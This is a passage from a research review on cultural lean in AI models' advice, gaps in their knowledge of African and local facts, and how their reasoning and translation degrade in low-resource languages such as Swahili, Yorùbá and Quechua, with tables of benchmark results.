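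The +0.76 figure therefore does not measure the distance between models' advice and local values. The ratings of the advice are still usable, and they average about 3.8, on the individualist side of the midpoint. Adding the survey scores back to the gaps gives ratings of about 4.3 for the advice on the wife's career, 4.2 on the arranged marriage and 3.1 on the manager. The advice was still more individualist on marriage than on work, but the workplace advice was roughly balanced, not deferential.

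Even this depends on the two judges, whose ratings correlated at only .575, so one judge's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging over hundreds of responses removes much of the random disagreement but not any bias the judges share, and no human raters checked their ratings.

The choice of dilemmas may also have raised the ratings. In most of them, the user wants the individualist option and the family or workplace opposes it, so a model that always sides with the user would score as individualist. No dilemma has a user who wants to honor a family tradition while friends urge independence. In one dilemma, a doctor has recommended therapy and the family objects, so the "individualist" answer also follows the doctor's advice.

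*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) provides some support using a different design. Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 55 World Values Survey items, both as survey questions and as requests for advice. The model's values most resembled those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, and on most items they fell outside the range of all surveyed populations.

### Choosing between ten cultures' answers

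*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tested 17 models on dilemmas instead of using survey scores. The 2,182 dilemmas covered family, work, education and other parts of life. Each had ten possible answers, each written to fit one of ten groups of societies defined by GLOBE, a research project on culture and leadership. The models did not see which group an answer represented. The researchers rotated the order of the answers, and position had a negligible effect on the results.

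Choosing at random would give each group 10 percent. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, averaging 20.2 percent and ranging from 16.1 percent for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Nordic answer also came first in all seven subject areas, with its highest share (23.9 percent) on family questions. Germanic Europe followed with 12.4 percent. Eastern Europe (5.6 percent) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8 percent) came last.

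The pattern is very consistent, but "Western" describes it only loosely. Answers for Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 11.5 percent, slightly more than the 11.3 percent for the English-speaking group. Loyalty to family or group was the most common reason in the models' explanations of their choices, appearing in 38.2 percent of them, while gender equality appeared in only 5.7 percent.

A deeper problem is that another model, OpenAI's o3, wrote all the answers, in English, so the "Nordic" answer is o3's one-sentence idea of Nordic advice. Human reviewers judged each answer reasonable for its group, but nobody asked people from different countries to choose among the ten. If o3 made the Nordic answers sound gentle and sensible and the Eastern European ones stern, people in Warsaw or Cairo might prefer the Nordic ones too. The study shows that models prefer similar advice, but it doesn't show how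 much their preferences differ from people's.

### When a model is stricter than people are

Respect for local culture can also go wrong. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how models choose between following a custom and allowing a personal preference that conflicts with it. At a dinner in India, for instance, the custom is to wait for the host, but a guest would like to start while the food is hot.

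The researchers built nearly 319,000 variants of such scenarios and tested six main models. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference in roughly a third of cases, while Mistral almost never did. The models were more lenient in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Llama allowed the preference most often for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least often for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

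A model that favors custom over personal preference is not necessarily at fault, since people usually do the same. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in 63 of the scenarios. Participants favored the personal preference in 23.9 percent of answers in both India and the United Kingdom, 22.9 percent in the United States, 33.9 percent in South Africa and 42.1 percent in Brazil. Indian participants were no more bound by custom than British or American ones. However, the figures combine scenarios set at home and abroad, and participants recruited online may not be typical of their countries.

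When the models answered the same questions, Qwen, GPT and Llama chose the custom more often than people did, while OLMo allowed the preference too often. DeepSeek and Mistral were closest to people overall. Mistral's result is surprising because it almost never allowed a preference in the larger test. The question format evidently affects the answers a good deal, so it is uncertain how large these errors are in ordinary conversation. The two-option format also excludes tactful responses, such as a guest asking the host whether to start.

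Over-application is clearest in how models treat locals. On average, models were least likely to allow a preference when both people in the scenario came from the same country, as if a local had less excuse than a foreigner. But human participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, so models apply customs most strictly to the people who know best that those customs are negotiable.

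This fault can exist alongside a lean toward individualism, because the two kinds of test give the model different cues. Jeripity Venkata's prompts focus on the user's own wishes, while those of Borah and colleagues state the local custom. Naming a country may be enough to make the model apply that country's customs. In the advice audit, advice on the same English dilemmas was rated 3.05 when the user claimed to be from India and 4.40 when the user claimed to be from Germany. The more family-minded advice might suit many Indian users. But if a woman in Delhi is trying to get out of an engagement her parents arranged, the model could give her parents' view extra weight because of where she lives.

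### What happens in real conversations?

All these dilemmas were written for experiments, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, can observe what users ask. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended substantially on judgment. They then had Claude label the values in its own responses, which protected users' privacy but may have favored the values Claude was trained to recognize.

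The most common values have little to do with culture. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. In relationship advice, Claude appealed disproportionately to "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". "Healthy boundaries" comes from Western therapy and fits the lean toward individual choice, although a model could also use the phrase to help a user stay on good terms with a demanding family. "Filial piety", or duty to one's parents, also appeared, but only among the many rare values.

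Claude supported the values that users expressed in about 43 percent of the conversations and resisted them in 5.4 percent, mostly when users wanted something harmful. In another 6.6 percent, disproportionately conversations about mental health and relationships, it acknowledged the user's concern but redirected it toward another perspective. If Claude's advice has a cultural slant, these conversations are a likely place for it to affect users. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't compare users by country and it reduced every value to a short English label.

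A later analysis, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), compared 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often joked and praised the user's work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. These differences do not follow a Western/non-Western divide, and the four dimensions in the analysis capture only 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. But the differences could affect the help people get. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that Claude's feedback could make sound more or less promising depending on whether the user asked in Hindi or Russian. Anthropic does not yet know how much of this variation its users would want.

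## Which parts of the world do models know least about?

Gaps in models' factual knowledge are easier to measure than gaps in values, because researchers can check an answer about a country's birth rate against a published figure but have no answer key for marriage advice. The clearest gaps are in official statistics about African countries and in facts that appear mainly in local sources. A ranking of continents is much less certain, because the scores depend heavily on which questions researchers ask.

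### Separating language from knowledge

When a model answers a question about Nigeria wrongly in Yorùbá, the cause may be a *language effect* (it can give the fact in another language but not in Yorùbá) or a *knowledge effect* (it lacks the fact in every language). Training on more Yorùbá text might fix a language effect, but fixing a knowledge effect requires training on facts about Nigeria.

Two tests from 2024 could not separate the effect of country from the effect of language. WorldBench asked models the same questions about many countries' World Bank statistics and found large gaps in accuracy between countries, but it asked only in English. BLEnD covered everyday life in 13 languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models did well on BLEnD's questions about American culture and much worse on its questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. That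 comparison changes both the country and the language, so either could explain the drop.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, varied the two independently. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. Most ask for a figure about population or health, such as the country's fertility rate. The team put the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, using the nearest local equivalent where a direct swap would sound odd. With five languages and three countries, each model had to give 1,500 answers, which Claude Opus 5 graded against official figures. These are the average scores of the eight models tested, in percent:

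| Country asked about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

The models score about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries when all the questions are in English, so language cannot explain that gap. Scores on Nigeria drop 9 points when the models are tested on the same facts in Yorùbá instead of English, which is a language effect. No model scored above 31 percent on Nigeria in any language, while the three strongest (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored between 66 and 79 percent on the other two countries in English.

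Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect is more than three times as large as the language effect. This understates the importance of language, because they measured the language effect on questions about Nigeria, few of which the models answered correctly even in English. Compared with English questions about the United Kingdom, asking about Nigeria lowers accuracy by 29 points, and asking in Yorùbá lowers it by 22. Switching from English to Yorùbá reduces the number of correct answers by about 44 percent for either country.

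However, the averages combine two different groups of models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered questions about Britain and America nearly as well in Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 got about two-thirds fewer right in those languages than in English. For the strongest models, missing knowledge is a bigger problem than the language of the question.

The team also kept the questions in Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English, which hardly helped. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 points for Hausa and +1.9 for Yorùbá, so difficulty in writing the answer isn't the main cause of the errors. Afolabi and colleagues infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá has not learned the fact, but one of their own examples contradicts this. All eight models correctly gave the age range of the women interviewed for a 2024 survey (15 to 49)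 when asked in English, but only four did when asked in Yorùbá. The other four therefore failed somewhere between reading the question and retrieving the fact.

Two of the eight were small models that developers had adapted to African languages. One, N-ATLaS, had trained on about 200,000 Igbo examples, yet it answered only 6 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly in Igbo and 15 percent in English. Low scores are expected from a model far smaller than the leading ones, but training on a language evidently doesn't by itself teach a model the facts these questions test.

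### Statistics are missing more often than names

The same team then tested Claude Opus 5 in English on 6,689 questions about all 54 African countries. The model correctly answered 98 percent of the questions on politics and 96 percent of those on culture, but only 26 percent of those on statistics. The politics and culture questions cover well-known facts, such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so testing only those would make the model seem to know Africa better than it does.

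Overall scores ranged from 28.8 percent for Chad to 58.4 percent for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36 percent. Four-fifths of the questions are statistical, so the scores mostly measure the model's recall of official figures.

The 26 percent result on this larger test doesn't by itself establish that models know less about Africa, because the test included no countries outside Africa and models do poorly on numerical questions everywhere. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, an earlier test on American counties, in which models answered 56.8 percent of narrative questions correctly but under 15.5 percent of numerical ones. The three-country grid is stronger evidence, because the models did more than twice as well on comparable British and American figures.

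Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the problem is the figures' format. African statistics are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, and models learn mostly from prose. That can't be the whole explanation, since British and American figures also start out in tables. Perhaps journalists and textbook writers repeat the British and American figures in prose far more often, though Afolabi and colleagues did not test this.

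The grid is also seriously limited because 81 of its 100 Nigerian questions draw on a single report, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. A model that had learned the contents of that report could answer most of the questions, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests of what models know about Nigeria.

The report is also recent, and some models may have finished training before it could be included in their data. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy was about as low on the 2006 census (9.2 percent) as on the 2024 survey (8.6 percent). But only three questions concern the 2006 census. Across eight models and five languages, 9.2 percent is about 11 correct answers out of 120, which is too few to rule out the report's recency as a cause of the low accuracy.

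### When does language matter more?

*Afri-MCQA* (2026), a study of African culture, reached the opposite conclusion about which effect is larger. Tonja, Anand and colleagues had native speakers in 12 countries write roughly 7,500 question-and-answer pairs on pictures of local life, in English and 15 African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, chose the right option 78.7 percent of the time in English and 76.3 percent in the African languages. Four smaller models with downloadable weights scored 11 to 20 points lower in the African languages than in English.

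For comparison, the team gave the models two tests that depend less on African culture, one of general knowledge and one of reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. On the reasoning test, models scored between 13 and 47 points lower in African languages than in English. Because these losses were larger than those on the cultural questions, Tonja and colleagues concluded that weak language understanding is the main limitation.

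Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of fact. A change of language can only make a model miss questions it could otherwise answer. If the training text covers everyday culture well, the model can answer many questions about it, and a poor command of Igbo or Amharic can make it miss a lot of them. If official statistics are mostly absent from the text, the model has few correct answers to lose. The grid fits this reasoning, since using Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on Britain and America but only 9 on Nigeria.

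*Afri-MCQA* supports this account less well than it seems to. Its supposed measure of cultural knowledge is the difference between scores in English and in African languages on the same questions, which is a language effect by *NaijaFacts*'s definition. The error rate in English is a better sign of missing knowledge. Gemini got 21 percent of the questions wrong in English, and its error rate was only about 2 percentage points higher in African languages. The larger of the two Qwen models got 50 percent wrong in English, and its error rate was 18 points higher in African languages. By this measure, missing knowledge was the larger problem for culture too, although some of the English errors must come from misreading the pictures.

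There is better evidence elsewhere that the type of fact matters. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 questions, mostly from exams, in 91 languages and 86 countries. They separated widely documented facts about a region, such as major historical events, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and vernacular food. (GPT-5.5 did the sorting and agreed with human labels 76 percent of the time on a sample.) These are the average scores of four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7:

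| Type of question | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere (such as mathematics) | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| Widely documented regional fact | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | 69.3 | 60.8 |

In the original languages, the models did 14.5 points worse on local facts than on widely documented ones. Translating the questions into English widened the gap. Unlike the models in *NaijaFacts*, these did worse in English on average. Part of that loss probably comes from the translation itself, since the models lost 2 points even on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, and translation is likely to distort local terms more than mathematical ones. Most of the downloadable models, however, did better in English.

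The models failed on some regional facts in both versions, and these facts clustered in particular countries. They are this study's closest equivalent to the missing Nigerian statistics.

A local language may therefore help a model retrieve local facts even if the model handles that language badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to isolate this benefit with about 80 models and 13 languages. They estimated each model's ability on a common scale, then calculated:

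local-language advantage = (local − English, on cultural questions) − (local − English, on neutral questions)

The second bracket measures how well the model handles the language in general. For French, the average differences were +0.42 on cultural questions and −0.37 on neutral ones, so the advantage was 0.42 − (−0.37) = 0.79. For Telugu and Nepali, the averages were −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on neutral ones, so the advantage was 0.95. Speakers of those two languages would still do better in English on both kinds of question, but they would lose much less by using their own language on cultural questions. The advantage was positive in 98 percent of model-language combinations.

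The true advantage is probably smaller. Zhang and colleagues assumed that translation doesn't change how hard a question is. But the neutral questions were originally in English, and the cultural ones were originally in the local language. Poor translation would lower local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects would make the advantage look larger. Native speakers discarded poor English translations of the cultural questions, which should limit the second effect.

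### Can the continents be ranked?

Other researchers have compared whole continents, and their rankings differ. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs by one artist that were nominated for a particular award. Models did best on South American, North American and European subjects, and worst on African and Asian ones. The high South American scores come from a small sample, since 78 percent of the questions concern North America.

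In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Mosolova and Seddah report nearly the reverse for Africa and Europe. They gave 30 models 8,640 quiz questions in French. The North American models averaged 61 percent on questions about Africa and 53 percent on those about Europe, and the European models averaged 57 and 52 percent. The models also scored high on questions about North America.

Mosolova and Seddah attribute much of this to the mix of questions. The African questions include Ancient Egypt and famous cities, which encyclopedias cover thoroughly, while the European ones include French cheeses, Belgian beers and long-forgotten comedians. A score on Ancient Egypt is weak evidence of how well a model would serve someone in present-day Cairo. Another model assigned the continent labels, and some may be wrong.

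Neither study used the same questions for every continent, so neither can separate knowledge of a place from the difficulty of the subject. Overall scores can also hide regional gaps, both in these studies and in more widely used tests. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that only 8.4 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a leading test of factual accuracy, refer to the Global South, and about a third of those concern Colombia.

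A better-balanced comparison comes from Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*. They took 100 news statements from each of six regions, half of them true and half false, and asked three models from 2024 to judge each statement as true, false or unclear. The models first worked from memory, then with a tool for searching Wikipedia, and finally with the relevant news article or fact-check in front of them. In this table, "North" means North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and "South" means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East:

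| Model | Memory: North / South | Wikipedia: North / South | Right article: North / South |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 / 55.3 | 42.3 / 23.3 | 99.7 / 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 / 77.7 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 99.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 72.0 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

Every model scored lowest on Africa when answering from memory, at 43, 66 and 67 percent, compared with 75, 97 and 96 percent for North America. The gap between North and South almost disappeared when the models had the right article, so they could judge statements about Africa well once they had the information.

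Access to Wikipedia doubled Claude's gap from 14 to 29 points and slightly widened Llama's, while GPT-4o's stayed at 19. But the study counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, and with Wikipedia GPT-4o gave that verdict on 396 of the 600 statements. When it answered "true" or "false", it was right in 197 of 204 cases. Most of its wrong answers were therefore "unclear" verdicts, which do less harm than confident errors but are still not much help to a reader in Nairobi who wants to know whether a story is true.

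Language models may miss the local press even when they search the whole web. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. Searching the web might still work better than relying on Wikipedia, which is a poor source for local news.

### Whose version of a country do models give?

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. When a user asks for an essay on the Tigray War or the partition of India, a model must also choose which claims to include, and every claim could be true while the selection still follows one country's account.

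Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied these selections are. They gave 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, the same 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, most of them people and events from 12 countries. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated diversity with a formula from ecology, where it measures the variety of species:

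diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is one group's share of all claims, and the sum runs over every group. If a model makes four different claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 70 percent of the total and the other three make up 10 percent each, diversity falls to about 2.6.

Newer models were more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with an average score of 2,621, but the first 40 Google results for each topic were more diverse, scoring 3,110. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more and repeat the same common claims.

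Giving the models search results increased diversity more for the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for other countries. The team ran its searches from the United States, and the gains were larger for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73).

Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones. For the other three, the difference was not significant.

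The prompts were in English, so this is good evidence about what people get when they ask in English. It doesn't settle what the models contain, since the studies by Zhang and by Romanou suggest that a question in the local language can bring out facts that an English one does not. The choice of topics may also have favored English, because each one needed a reasonably developed article on English Wikipedia. The rise in diversity is encouraging, but the measure counts different claims without checking whether they are true, so a model that invented more facts could score higher.

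## How much worse do models reason in languages with little text?

How much worse models reason in languages with little text depends mainly on the model. Some small models that anyone can download lose nearly all their ability to answer school mathematics or medical questions when asked in Swahili. Stronger commercial models do much better in Swahili but still do badly in languages such as Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. In the small models, most of the loss comes from misreading the question.

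### Which stage fails?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that the trace is nearly always in English, even when the model answers in another language. A model given a problem in Swahili can therefore go wrong in understanding the question, solving it, or putting the result back into Swahili.

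*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. While reasoning in English about a Swahili problem on oranges, the model wrote "This is confusing", then ignored that one orange was bad and got the wrong answer.

To measure how much each stage matters, the team gave the model 125 school mathematics problems in each of ten languages and then repeated the test with two changes. To remove misreadings, they put a correct English translation of the question at the start of the trace. To remove errors of expression, they took the answer from the trace instead of from the final response. They attributed whatever gap remained to reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers with and without the translation:

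| Language | Question alone | With English translation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 |

Taking the answer from the trace raised the Swahili score only to 31.7, and both changes together raised it to 90.1. A stage's contribution is the average gain from fixing it, with and without the other fix:

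understanding = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55 points

expression = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25 points

reasoning = (96.5 − 29.3) − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4 points

Misreading therefore accounts for 87 percent of the gap between Swahili and English. The same calculation gives only 22 percent for German, where the gap is much smaller. "Reasoning" is the remainder in this method, so it includes anything else the two changes did not fix.

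The team also compared five models with between 1.7 and about 20 billion parameters. The better a model translated a language into English, the closer its mathematics score in that language tended to come to its best score (a correlation of 0.95). The largest model, gpt-oss-20b, started with a smaller gap, averaging 91 percent of its best score across the ten languages, compared with 82 percent for Qwen3-4B.

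Skorobogat and colleagues seem to contradict this finding. They classified by hand the errors that a far larger model, Qwen3-235B, made on competition mathematics in 11 languages. Most were errors in logic or calculation, and in French, Russian and Thai, none came from misreading the question.

However, Skorobogat and colleagues counted all errors, including those the model would also make in English, while Kang and colleagues measured only the extra errors in other languages. On the hardest problems in the Kang study, Qwen3-4B got 46 percent wrong in English and 71 percent wrong in Swahili. Most of the Swahili errors would be expected in any language, but supplying a translation removed 22 of the 25 extra percentage points. A model as large as Qwen3-235B probably also misreads less, at least in languages with plenty of text.

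### Does the reasoning itself get worse?

There is some evidence that it does, but the effect looks small beside that of misreading.

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for patterns of internal activity that appeared when a model solved a problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. They then strengthened those patterns while the model wrote its solution in the other language, without changing how it had processed the question. Any improvement would suggest that the model could do the reasoning but that the other language had not fully triggered it.

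Strengthening the selected patterns raised Gemma-2-9B's score on Swahili school mathematics from 75.6 to 79.2 percent, which closed about a quarter of the gap with English. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 15.2 to 19.6 percent, closing about 6 percent of the gap. These gains are uncertain because, in a check on harder problems, strengthening randomly chosen patterns worked slightly better than strengthening the selected ones in Vietnamese, though worse in Thai and Korean. The two models are close in size and both score about 90 percent or more in English, but their starting scores in Swahili differ by 60 points, so size alone is a poor guide to how a model will do.

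A different test looks for hidden reasoning, meaning that a model has effectively reached the answer before writing it down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They made each model reason in the language of the question, cut its trace short at every tenth of its length, and demanded an answer. Their score averages this quantity over all the cuts:

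accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers already written in the visible trace)

Suppose a model answers half the problems correctly when given 30 percent of its trace, and the answer had already appeared in a fifth of those cases. The 30 percent cut then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

On school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition problems, scores were close to zero in every language, so the models depended on writing out their steps.

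The lower hidden-reasoning scores in Swahili mostly reflect lower accuracy. With the 32-billion version, average accuracy over all the cuts was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Dividing the hidden-reasoning scores by these figures shows that 71 percent of the correct answers in English, and 79 percent in Swahili, came before the answer had appeared in the trace. The test doesn't show whether the model misread the Swahili problems it got wrong or reasoned badly about them.

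Models can also do worse when a task mixes languages that have plenty of text. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Gemma-3-27B questions that required combining several documents. One document might name the actress who played a character in a film, and another might give the government post she later held. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. For English questions that needed two documents, the score fell from 56.1 to 50.8 when at least one document was in French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese. For questions that needed four, it fell from 40.5 to 30.9. Most errors were wrong facts or imprecise answers, not mistranslations of the right answer. Meng and colleagues classify these as failures of reasoning, though a model could also get a fact wrong by misreading a document.

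### Correct answers in the wrong language

Errors of expression hardly mattered in the mathematics tests, where the answer is usually a number. They matter much more in medicine. Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-MED*, built a set of open-ended medical questions in 13 languages from MedlinePlus, a health website run by the US government. GPT-4o drafted the questions separately in each language, and clinicians and native speakers checked them. The researchers scored whether an answer was correct and, separately, whether it was in the language of the question. These are results, in percent, for a model with 7 billion parameters and for GPT-5-mini, a commercial model whose size OpenAI has not published:

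| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | GPT-5-mini: correct | GPT-5-mini: right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 67.9 | 93.6 | 98.6 |
| Hausa | 5.1 | 89.9 | 43.0 |
| Swahili | 0.0 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.0 | 57.0 | 32.3 |
| Amharic | 1.0 | 41.9 | 24.8 |

GPT-5-mini answered 90 percent of the Hausa questions correctly but wrote only 43 percent of its answers in Hausa. So at least 47 percent of its answers were correct but in another language, which is little use to a patient who reads only Hausa.

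Stronger models are not better in every language. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answered 70 percent of the Amharic questions correctly and nearly always responded in Amharic, but it got only 26 percent right in Yoruba. A small model need not fail, either. After Onyame and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar questions, it got 36 percent right in Swahili and 41 percent in Yoruba.

These comparisons are approximate because the questions differ between languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 24 percent in French is also hard to believe. Much weaker models scored far higher, which suggests a fault in how the researchers ran the model.

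### Where has the gap nearly closed?

Scores on translated mathematics or knowledge tests can be misleading evidence that a model works well in many languages, though developers often report them for this purpose. Skorobogat and colleagues compared six versions of leading open models and found that their ranking on translated competition mathematics closely followed their ranking on English competition mathematics (a correlation of 0.94) but had almost no relation to how users rated them in other languages (−0.09). Six versions is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a model that gets better at mathematics will score higher on a mathematics test in any language it can read.

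The team's alternative was to have each model translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another model compared the result with the original. It deducted 1 point for a slight awkwardness, 5 for a change of meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning, and a text passed with at least 80 points out of 100. These are the percentages of texts that passed:

| Chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-235B |
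|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0 | 90.5 | 62.5 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 | 48.0 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash has nearly closed the gap between the European and South Asian chains, but not the gap for the African and South American ones. It passed 97.0 percent of texts across all the chains of well-resourced languages and 59.2 percent across the two low-resource chains. The next-best model on those two chains, Gemma-4-31B, passed 32.0 percent. Qwen3-235B is several times larger than Gemma but scored close to zero, partly because its developers do not claim to support languages such as Quechua and Amharic.

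Errors accumulate over five translations, so a chain exaggerates the failures that a user who needs only one language would see. If every step were independent and equally risky, Gemini's 78.5 percent on the African chain would mean that about 95 percent of texts passed each step. But the risk varies by language, and a model that handles Portuguese and Spanish well can still fail the whole chain because of Quechua.

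In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) avoided this problem by having each English sentence translated into a single language and back. Between March and July 2026, they tested 53 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 29 languages. Translation quality closely followed a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share). English makes up 41 percent of the archive, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about 0.0001 percent. Translation was still much worse for languages with little text, but the gap shrank with successive model releases.

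A model can get better at translating a language without mastering its grammar. The same team had linguists write sentences that test grammatical rules English lacks, then kept those that were hardest for models to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. This selection makes the score lower than it would be on ordinary text. The models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences, so they may also miss grammatical mistakes in their own writing.

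For the strongest models, the gap is small in most widely used languages and can be small even in some with little text. Afolabi and colleagues found a small gap in Nigerian languages when they asked about Britain and America.

### Is reasoning in English a harmless fix?

If models reason best in English, they can be allowed to reason in it, or every question can be translated into English first. Kang and colleagues translated selectively. They trained a detector to spot when Qwen3-4B had misread a question, and supplied an English translation only in those cases. The system translated 19 percent of school mathematics questions across the ten languages, and average accuracy rose from 81.1 to 88.0 percent, close to the 89.4 percent from translating everything. In Swahili it translated 86 percent of the questions, and accuracy rose from 29.3 to 81.3 percent. The translator was GPT-4.1, a much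 stronger model that could presumably have answered many of the questions itself, so the method is most useful where a small model has to answer the questions, for example because it is cheaper.

Making a model reason in the user's language can make its answers worse. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) started Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning traces with a phrase in the prompt's language to make it continue in that language. Its score on competition mathematics in languages other than English fell from 39.8 to 27.6 percent, and its score for open-ended writing fell by a similar amount. In many traces, the model got stuck repeating itself.

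The same team still argues that English should not be the default, for two main reasons. One is that a model can lose meaning when it restates a question in English. Quechua, for example, has one word for a "we" that includes the listener and another for a "we" that does not. If a letter says that "we" must pay a fee, the reader can tell from the word whether she has to pay, but a plain English translation would drop that information. The risk is greatest when the model receives only the translation. A model that reasons in English but also has the original question can, in principle, check it.

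The team's own results show little sign of such losses, although the concern is reasonable. They trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model on the same material, except that one learned to reason in English and the other in the language of the prompt. On two tests of culturally specific reasoning, where in-language reasoning should help most, the English version scored slightly higher (72.3 against 70.7 percent, and 42.6 against 39.8). Both tests are multiple-choice, so they could miss a loss of tone or intent. The evidence of loss is stronger for translating the question itself, which lowered commercial models' scores on local facts in the study by Romanou and colleagues.

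The other objection is that people who cannot read English cannot check the steps. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where a patient or nurse may need to know why a model reached its conclusion. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, found that when models misread a question, their traces often included doubts about its meaning, but their final answers were still confident. A Swahili speaker who reads no English would miss those doubts.

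A readable trace would only partly solve the problem, because it may not show how the model reached its answer. In the truncation tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got about a fifth of the school problems right in languages such as English and French before it had written any steps. A reader could still catch a misread question or a statement of uncertainty, which may be the most useful things to catch in a language the model handles badly.

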